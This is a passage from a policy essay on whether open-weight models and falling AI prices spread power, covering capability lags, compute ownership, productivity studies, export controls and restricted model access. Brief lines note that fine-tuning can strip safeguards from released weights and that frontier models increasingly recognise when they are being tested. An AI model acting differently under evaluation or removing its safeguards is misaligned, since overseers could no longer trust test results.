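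The date was also very sensitive to the data. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest lag on the Intelligence Index at 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. A line from there to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, reaches zero in September 2026. Ending the line instead at a later model, GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, moves the date to the spring of 2027, about half a year later.

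There is also reason to expect the lag to stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Cloutier and colleagues describe how other developers catch up by working out what the leader did, copying it, and often training their own models on the leader's answers, a technique called distillation. A developer can only copy what exists, so these methods help less as the lag gets shorter, and a developer that wants to lead needs discoveries of its own.

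The gap has closed once already. Mozilla's July edition used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. According to a summary in IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, open models were about 8 percent behind in January 2024 and briefly drew level with the leading American ones after DeepSeek-R1 came out in early 2025. By March 2026 they were 3.3 percent behind again. This fits Cloutier and colleagues' account, in which the gap moves in cycles as a leading lab finds something new and the others copy it. A straight-line forecast based on a period when the gap is narrowing will therefore always predict parity.

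### Unreleased models and thresholds

All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka gives a similar warning. If a lab works with a model for three months before selling it, open models are 7.4 months behind the lab itself instead of 4.4, and the ratio of task lengths rises from 1.74 to 2.5. Comparing open models with what the lab itself can use is probably the better way to judge who holds power.

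An average lag also hides that some abilities arrive quite suddenly, because a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long task. Suppose that breaking into a network takes 30 steps and that a single mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will succeed in 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, of its attempts. At 99 percent per step, it will succeed in about 74 percent.

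AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a jump. The institute had models attack a simulated network with their safeguards switched off. Two recent OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026 never succeeded. When an ability arrives this suddenly, a four-month lag leaves some people with the ability and others with nothing close to it. Defenders could use those months to find and repair their weaknesses, and an attacker could do a lot of damage in the same time.

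A model well behind the frontier can also pass an important threshold. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 per attack, before users received the fixes.

The claim is strongest for tasks of fixed difficulty. Once an open model can diagnose a diseased cassava leaf, the farmer keeps that ability however far closed models advance. The claim is weaker where people compete, because the result depends on what the other side has. Langdon Winner made this point about personal computers and the National Security Agency in 1984. Gladstein's dissident is in both situations. An open model can help her write a plan and keep it private, but if the police use a better model to work out who is organising the protest, hers may not be enough.

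### Who runs the models

Mozilla surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData and found that 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But UC Today reports that fewer had open models in production (51 percent) than closed ones (63 percent). At small companies, the figures were 53 percent for open models and 54 percent for closed ones, while at the largest companies they were 57 and 73 percent.

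Mozilla blames a lack of good tools more than weak models. When developers named their difficulties, 27 percent cited infrastructure costs and 17 percent cited poor performance. Similar problems with tools and infrastructure are also why few people run their own mail server.

Most people can't run the largest open models on their own computers. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as 44 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 below. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models for home computers match the frontier within a year or less. If the lag is a full year and task length doubles at the rate Mozilla gives, closed models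 could do tasks about 4.5 times as long, which is the more relevant gap for someone who needs to keep a model at home.

Everyone else has to use a hosting company. Cloutier and colleagues report that one such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). This was twice what OpenAI was handling at the end of March for developers who build its models into their own products. A company that hosts open models has less power over its customers than OpenAI does, because a competitor can offer the same model. But the host can still read what customers send, so they give up the privacy that Gladstein values most.

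The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most used models had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. That month an open-weight model received the most requests for the first time, after Google had held first place for 51 weeks.

OpenRouter is a small part of the market, though. Its busiest model handled 18.4 trillion tokens in June, less than Fireworks processes in half a day. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) does not use OpenRouter's figures because the service has a limited set of users and attracts requests for models that are hard to get elsewhere. In July Mozilla estimated open models' share of all use at roughly a third, although they earned only 4 percent of the revenue.

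Longpre and colleagues studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted one download per user per day, and for their main trends they excluded models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody uses. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for between 40 and 60 percent of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out with open weights, and thousands of people adapted it to particular artistic styles. Developers outside the top twenty went from about 20 percent of downloads to more than half. Many people who had never worked for an AI company were building models that others wanted, much as Sernau had expected.

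Concentration began to rise again in 2025, mainly because of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but it was still low by the usual standard. The ten leading publishers' shares in the last year of the study, which ranged from 16.4 percent down to 2.2 percent, imply a concentration index between about 460 and 570, well below the 1,000 at which a market counts as moderately concentrated.

As with Amazon's marketplace, however, the result depends on who counts as the seller. The largest publisher, lmstudio-community, mostly repackages other developers' models, for example by storing each parameter with less precision so the model fits on a smaller machine. It and two similar groups had more than 22 percent of downloads. If those downloads count towards the companies that trained the models, the market may be much more concentrated.

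The number of open models is a poor guide to how far frontier capability has spread. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models and expects the trend to continue. In Longpre and colleagues' data, over a million of the 1.88 million models then on the site together accounted for only 2.4 percent of downloads. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so the open models people typically use are far from the frontier.

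### Who supplies them

A company that publishes one model's weights doesn't have to publish the next one's. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Spark Open.

Alibaba has been more consistent, but its record does not support the claim, because it leads in downloads with small models and keeps its best one closed. Its Qwen models are the most popular open family, with almost a billion downloads by March 2026. Yet it withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, in September 2025, and those of Qwen4-Max in November 2026, when Bloomberg reported the launch.

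Companies release models for reasons that can change. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, lists among other reasons making a product cheap to increase demand for something else the company sells. That describes Zuckerberg's reasoning in 2024 fairly well, but it stops applying if the company decides to sell the model itself.

Some developers already reserve part of that business. Lambert notes that the licences for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require hosting services with more than $20 million in revenue to sign a separate agreement with the developer. Courts have hardly tested such terms. By contrast, DeepSeek uses a standard licence that lets anyone sell access to its models.

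Open-source software protects its users better than open-weight models do when a developer stops releasing openly, because users can carry on from the last open version, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. People can keep adapting the last open version of an AI model too, but making a much better one usually requires a new training run, with enormous compute and data that the developer probably never published. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Groups such as the Allen Institute for AI do publish everything, but their models are well behind the frontier.

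If every developer stopped publishing weights today, people would keep the open models they have, but the lag behind closed models would grow by a month each month. After a year it would be 16.4 months by Mozilla's estimate. At the same doubling time, closed models could then do tasks about eight times as long as open ones could, up from 1.74 times now.

The companies that have published large open models are unlikely to all stop at once. They include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon, and they compete with one another. Meta's retreat had little visible effect. Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, when Llama was often the leading open family, and by four months in early 2026. This is the best evidence that the supply of open models doesn't depend on any one company.

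But the suppliers are not fully independent. Most of the strongest are Chinese, so a single decision in Beijing could affect nearly all of them, and politicians in Washington have already debated a ban. American support may also be weaker than the number of companies suggests. Gladstein reports that the chip maker Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, and that people in the industry feared American support for open weights would dwindle when Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned.

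## The claim that cheap AI will level the field

People who can't train or run a large model can still pay to use one, and the price has been falling fast. Many people therefore expect AI to disperse power whether or not anyone publishes model weights. The strongest version of their claim is that any given capability soon costs so little that one person or a small firm can do what only large organisations could before. The price data support this for many kinds of work. But a lower price helps rich buyers as well as poor ones, so poor buyers who compete with rich ones may be no better placed than before.

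### Masnick's Saturday

In *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026), published on the technology site Techdirt, the site's founder, Mike Masnick, argues that AI could level the field for individuals. In the mid-1990s he learned to build websites by opening other people's pages, copying the code and changing it. Amateurs like him stopped, he says, because attractive pages came to need skills that nobody could pick up in an afternoon, and because social networks offered a text box and far more readers than a home-made site would get.

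Masnick thinks coding agents can solve both problems. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects programs from a description in ordinary language. One Saturday, an agent built him a video conferencing system with features he had wanted for years, in less time than he took to put up a fence. His staff now hold meetings on the system.

Masnick's meeting tool is good evidence about skill but much weaker evidence about centralisation, because a tool for a few colleagues doesn't need an audience. Like the VisiCalc spreadsheet in 1979, it works just as well if nobody else has a copy. Someone who builds a better Facebook in a day still has to persuade people to leave the old one, and easier programming removes only part of the work of winning an audience. Masnick also depends on the companies that sell the agents, though he keeps the finished program if they raise their prices.

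### What people concluded from DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, and OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

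Marc Andreessen, who had forecast in the 1990s that no single company would control the Internet, called DeepSeek's R1 "a profound gift to the world". Investors seemed to conclude that a leading model no longer needed huge numbers of chips. They had in mind DeepSeek's estimate that it cost $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. But that estimate covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for the chips. DeepSeek said in its paper that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

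Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, predicted that cheaper AI would increase demand for it, and so far he has been right. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course for $770 billion of capital spending that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. R1 showed that a company much smaller than OpenAI could come close to its best public model within months, but not that staying at the frontier had become cheap.

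### Sixtyfold in 45 months

Mozilla tracked the lowest list price of a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of early 2023. It fell about 60-fold in 45 months. The average change per year is

60^(12/45) ≈ 3

so the price fell by about two-thirds a year, or by half every seven or eight months. A job that cost $1,000 at the start would cost about $17 at the end.

Users got the full reduction only if they kept switching to the cheapest model. The price per token is also an imperfect guide to the price of a finished job, because models that reason at length use many more tokens. Still, even a much smaller fall would have made this capability affordable for almost anyone with a bank card.

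Prices can also rise. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first list-price increase for an open model that Mozilla recorded. If prices otherwise fall threefold a year, increases of that size cancel 9 to 17 months of progress. DeepSeek's customers can move to another host of the same model, and competition between hosts can limit their profit margins, but it can't make chips plentiful. Every host needs chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that their hourly price had risen by about 30 percent that year.

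The cost of competing at the frontier has risen steeply. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Annualised, that is about a 90-fold increase, over roughly the period in which GPT-4's level of ability became 60 times cheaper. Some of this money goes to serving customers rather than building better models. At OpenAI, research and training took about half of the compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If Anthropic's split is similar, it still spends around $20 billion a year on building better models.

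### A hundred dollars and a hundred million

Suppose an AI system charges $10 for a unit of work. A person with $100 can buy 10 units, and a firm with $100 million can buy 10 million. If the price falls tenfold, the person can buy 100 units and the firm 100 million. Both get ten times more, and the ratio between them is still one to a million. For budgets b and B and a price p,

(b/p) / (B/p) = b/B

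The price cancels out, just as the price of chips cancelled out of Gilder's comparison between citizens and the police.

How much the ratio matters depends on the kind of work. Some tasks have a ceiling, a point beyond which more AI adds nothing. If a tax return takes 50 units to get right, the person couldn't afford it at the old price but can at the new one. The firm could spend all 100 million of its units on the same return without improving it. Translating a letter and making a meeting tool for one's own staff also have ceilings. On such tasks, cheap AI can put the person and the firm on equal terms even though their budgets are as unequal as before.

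In a contest, economists often assume that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort raised to some power r. If effort means units of AI, the person's chance against the firm is

(b/p)ʳ / [(b/p)ʳ + (B/p)ʳ] = bʳ / (bʳ + Bʳ)

and the price cancels again. With r = 1, the person has about one chance in a million both before and after the price falls. With r = 0.5 it is about one in a thousand, and with r = 0.1 it is one in five. The weaker side therefore does better in contests where extra effort soon stops making much difference. Lower prices don't turn other contests into that kind.

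In many situations, cheap AI would level the field only partly. A tenant facing eviction has to file a competent reply on time, and an AI draft that costs a dollar could save the home of someone who would otherwise have filed nothing. Once both sides have competent papers, the landlord's money becomes an advantage again. In job applications, cheap AI could leave poor applicants worse off. If every applicant can produce an excellent cover letter, employers learn less from the letters and may rely more on degrees and personal contacts, which poor applicants are less likely to have.

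### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. If no owner outside the five had more than 5 percent, the concentration index was between about 1,150 and 1,600. That is moderately concentrated under the US merger guidelines, and similar to the level for Web hosting in an average country.

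The companies that own AI chips often aren't the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. Epoch AI separately estimated how much compute five leading developers use, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company publishes how it divides its chips between AI research and its other businesses.

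The five together used about 6.1 million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. So the leading laboratories had not cornered the supply of compute, and much of the rest went to systems that choose what people see on social media, to smaller developers and to hosts of open models. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total. Epoch AI offers an illustration in which the two start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the total triples. After five years they would have

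20 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84 percent

Epoch AI calls this naive, and it would need an enormous amount of money, but it shows how quickly a moderate share could become a dominant one.

Renting also creates dependence. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to use a data centre owned by xAI, a direct competitor. Governments also have power over the chips, because most are in one country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

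The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the pursuit of ever larger models benefits companies that already own the infrastructure. It noted that the leading companies had hardly changed in two years. However, three of the six it named, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were fairly young. As with websites, newcomers can reach the top without reducing concentration, and two of these three got there with money from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

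### Kaplan's evidence

If better algorithms can replace chips, ownership of the chips should matter less. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published new evidence on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which records how well each generation of the company's models predicted text before further training. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. He also reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in a single training run.

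A run of that size, 10²⁶ operations, would cost roughly $140 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. This assumes a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 percent efficiency and costs $2 an hour, so that the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Algorithms are also much easier to copy than data centres. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow such progress dramatically. This suggests that a small laboratory can still find useful ideas.

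The same evidence also points to an advantage for the largest companies. A run that costs $140 million is less than 2 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. As with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the price of a final run excludes most of the cost of working out what to run. Barnett found that the compute needed for the more resource-intensive innovations doubles each year.

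Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship. If L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for experiments, then

rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

In this model, a laboratory with the same labour as another but 100 times the research compute progresses about eight times as fast. The research organisation METR had attributed 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half after accounting for the growth in research compute. The exponents are assumptions, though he argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on them. If he is right, cheap AI researchers will be most useful to whoever can afford the compute to test their ideas.

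Algorithms spread only when somebody publishes, leaks or rediscovers them. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. As long as its methods stay secret, they protect its lead much as a larger data centre would.

Anthropic also keeps its best models to itself for a time. In November 2026 its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it sold, scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap was wider than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which 机器之心 puts at 4.7 points. The person with $100 and the firm with $100 million can both buy Fable 5.2, but neither can buy the stronger model that Anthropic's own researchers use.

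### Barak's mainframes

In *All Watched Over*, published on Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares today's AI systems with IBM's mainframes. The hobbyists of the 1970s got the small, cheap machines they wanted, but Barak points out that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because developers make models more capable by using more compute, data and power. He worries that the few organisations able to afford the largest systems could capture all the economic value. But he doesn't think this is inevitable, since people and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency for more individual autonomy.

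He is right about the frontier, but the comparison is less discouraging than it looks. Large computers kept growing after 1975, and the fastest now fill whole buildings, but accountants could do their budgets without one. Similarly, an AI capability that once needed the best model in the world soon becomes available in a much cheaper one. How much power this disperses depends on how many important tasks reach a point where extra capability no longer helps, as spreadsheet work mostly did. In hacking and share trading, the more capable system usually keeps its advantage.

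For the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives and examined nearly 30 systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist at every other layer of the AI stack. They add that these alternatives don't have to match the frontier, which is true for tasks where extra capability stops helping beyond some point.

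But a working alternative may have very few users. The social network Diaspora worked for years without threatening Facebook. The layers also depend on one another. A cooperative that runs its own model is more independent than a customer of OpenAI, but it still needs chips from the same few manufacturers.

### What programmers shipped

Programming is the best place to test the claim, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, so that the comparison group would be less likely to be using AI. It estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

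With all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, which are versions for others to use.

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, since somebody has to review the code and decide what is fit to publish. Their model treats each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before (X) and human effort (H). Their estimates imply that these two inputs substitute for each other very poorly. With equal weights, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, the output of one stage is

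Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling X raises Y by 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of X raises it by only 26 percent. Free code is therefore most useful to whoever has people to check it, which favours a firm with a hundred reviewers over someone working alone. But commits increased more among developers who had been less active before, which gives some support to the claim that cheap AI will level the field.

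Demirer and colleagues also examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. Demirer and colleagues cite a similar pattern in publishing, where Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell.

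These measures miss one kind of levelling. The study excludes software that organisations make for their own use, so Masnick's meeting tool would add nothing to the count of apps or downloads, even though it does what he wanted. If AI mostly helps people make things for themselves, most of the benefit will not show up in public marketplaces.

### Who gains most at work

Early experiments suggested that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant solved about 14 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices solved about a third more, while the most experienced agents gained very little. The assistant had learned from records of past conversations, so it could pass on the best agents' practices to novices.

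Evidence from programming is less encouraging. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) uses software that recognises AI-written code to analyse contributions to Python projects from developers around the world. The final study, published in Science, covered more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers. According to Utrecht University's summary, *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, less experienced programmers used AI the most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains.

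This doesn't directly contradict Demirer and colleagues, because a developer can be experienced but not very active. The results may also differ from those in customer support because most support questions have a known answer, and a worker who has given it can't do much better. A programmer has to decide what to build and notice when the AI is wrong, and experience probably helps with both. The data also end in 2024, before most programmers had AI agents that could test and correct their own work, so novices may be getting more out of AI now.

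### Small firms and large ones

There is less evidence about firms. In Mozilla's survey of developers, larger companies were more likely than small ones to have closed models in production, but company size made little difference for open models. Large companies may find it easier to pay for closed models, or may simply have more uses for them. The survey is consistent with the hope that open models spread more evenly. But it measures whether a company uses AI at all, so a firm with one chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

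In an experiment in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult through WhatsApp. On average, it made no detectable difference to business results. Results improved by about 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment, but fell by about 8 percent for those whose businesses had been doing badly. The struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems, and a newer model might have given them better advice. Still, the gap between the stronger and weaker businesses grew even though everyone in the group got the same adviser for free.

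## The claim that access to AI cannot be restricted

The business owners in Kenya got their advice from a model that OpenAI could have withdrawn at any time. Many supporters of open weights think this kind of control cannot last. Anyone can copy a published model perfectly for almost nothing, and the copy works without contacting its developer. So they argue that once a capable model is published, neither governments nor laboratories can decide who has capable AI. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) makes the narrower claim that downloadable weights could make an American ban nearly impossible to enforce. The argument is right about models that are already public but much weaker about capable AI in general, because developers, chip makers, hosting companies and governments still have considerable control over who can use it.

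### Why nobody can recall published weights

People on different sides of this debate agree that releasing a model's weights is permanent. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies defended open weights in a public letter in July 2026, but they acknowledged that developers can't control weights after releasing them, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not sign the letter, but he made the same point in a reply on Anthropic's website. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out.

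Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model, a government orders them to delete it, and each of them obeys with a probability of 99.9 percent. The chance that every copy disappears is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. On average ten copies would survive, and any one of them could supply everybody else. As an attempt to destroy the model, the order would almost certainly fail. As an attempt to reduce its use, it might work very well, because 9,990 people would have stopped. Much of the disagreement about whether governments can restrict AI comes from confusing these two aims.

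The developer also loses control of the model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning (further training) on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Most people couldn't modify a very large model themselves, but a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. The developer can't force anyone to install a corrected version.

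### What a developer can do first

Because release is permanent, the decision to release matters more. Developers often withhold weights for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, and they can also delay a release to test for misuse. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good if released and a 20 percent chance of doing 50 units of harm. Releasing it at once has an expected value of

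0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2

so a careful developer would never publish it. But if a few months of testing cost 1 unit and revealed which case was true, the developer could publish only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. A developer who could withdraw a bad release would have much less need for the test. Real tests are less reliable than this one, partly because frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

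Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages for this reason in August 2026. The company first let vetted security partners try it in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. The model could still cause harm after this delay, since it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks in the October experiment.

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, to limit what the model could do (The Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, October). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failure rate. But its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement.

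Tse and colleagues consider filtering training data one of the most durable defences, because users can't reactivate an ability that a model never learned. They cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training. They also recognise that users can give a model the dangerous information that was filtered out, and that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which ability. Hacking is probably a hard case, since much of it is ordinary programming. A model trained without cyberattack material could still learn a lot from other code about how programs fail. Filtering also takes the skill away from defenders who want to test their own systems.

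### Chips and hosts

A copy of a model is useless without hardware to run it. If Kimi K3 needs 16 chips at $2 an hour each, running one copy all year costs about $280,000, while running it for ten hours costs $320. So the price of hardware hardly stops anyone from trying a large model, but it limits how much they can use it. A company that rents out the chips can also ask customers for identification and close their accounts.

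Governments can also restrict chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the terms several times. Amodei wants strict controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and action against smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States unless it can get American ones. Such controls can delay later models, though they can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

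It is hard to tell how well the chip controls work. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came third on the Intelligence Index at its launch, according to Lawfare, but nobody knows how good it would have been without the controls. Amodei attributes such results partly to smuggling and to distillation, which needs far less compute than training from scratch. He may be right, but the evidence from his own company is mixed. If algorithms account for most recent progress, as Kaplan found, a country short of chips can make up some of the difference, but the shortage still holds it back if laboratories need large amounts of compute to discover those algorithms.

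Hosting companies are the easiest point of control for a government that wants to affect ordinary users, because most people who use a large open model do so through one. If American cloud companies had to stop offering Kimi, most of its American customers would lose access the same day, even though the weights would still be on thousands of hard drives. But such a rule mainly stops people who obey the law. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using open models, partly because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

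### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that doesn't release its model's weights can choose each user individually. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos at the start of April 2026 and offered a preview only to selected organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's explanation that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix the weaknesses in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

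Anthropic's page on Project Glasswing, as the scheme is called, lists eleven outside launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, bringing the total to around 200 in over 15 countries, as 9to5Mac (2026) reported. Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among them.

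These are sensible grounds for choosing partners, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects a great many people. If open models trail Mythos Preview in hacking by the usual four to seven months, the first partners had until some time between August and November to make repairs. But the arrangement also concentrated power, because one company decided who could use the model. Its first choices included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. A small security firm that maintained no critical software had no obvious claim to access, even if its engineers were excellent.

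The government then took over part of the decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models entirely that night, according to Fortune (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government had still not published the order's text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

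Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes investors and executives who wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some American organisations once the government approved, and Fable 5 also became available again. Access to Mythos 5.1, a later model, was still limited to a few vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Governments and laboratories can therefore restrict closed models within hours, though no official could have disabled a model that people had already downloaded.

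### The American dispute of summer 2026

American officials had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence. It also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host such models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Two security offices considered a public warning. Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation blocked all four ideas, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

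Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived proposals to restrict Chinese AI developers. Some of the officials who had objected to them had left by then, and K3 was cheap and nearly as good as the best American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that senior officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

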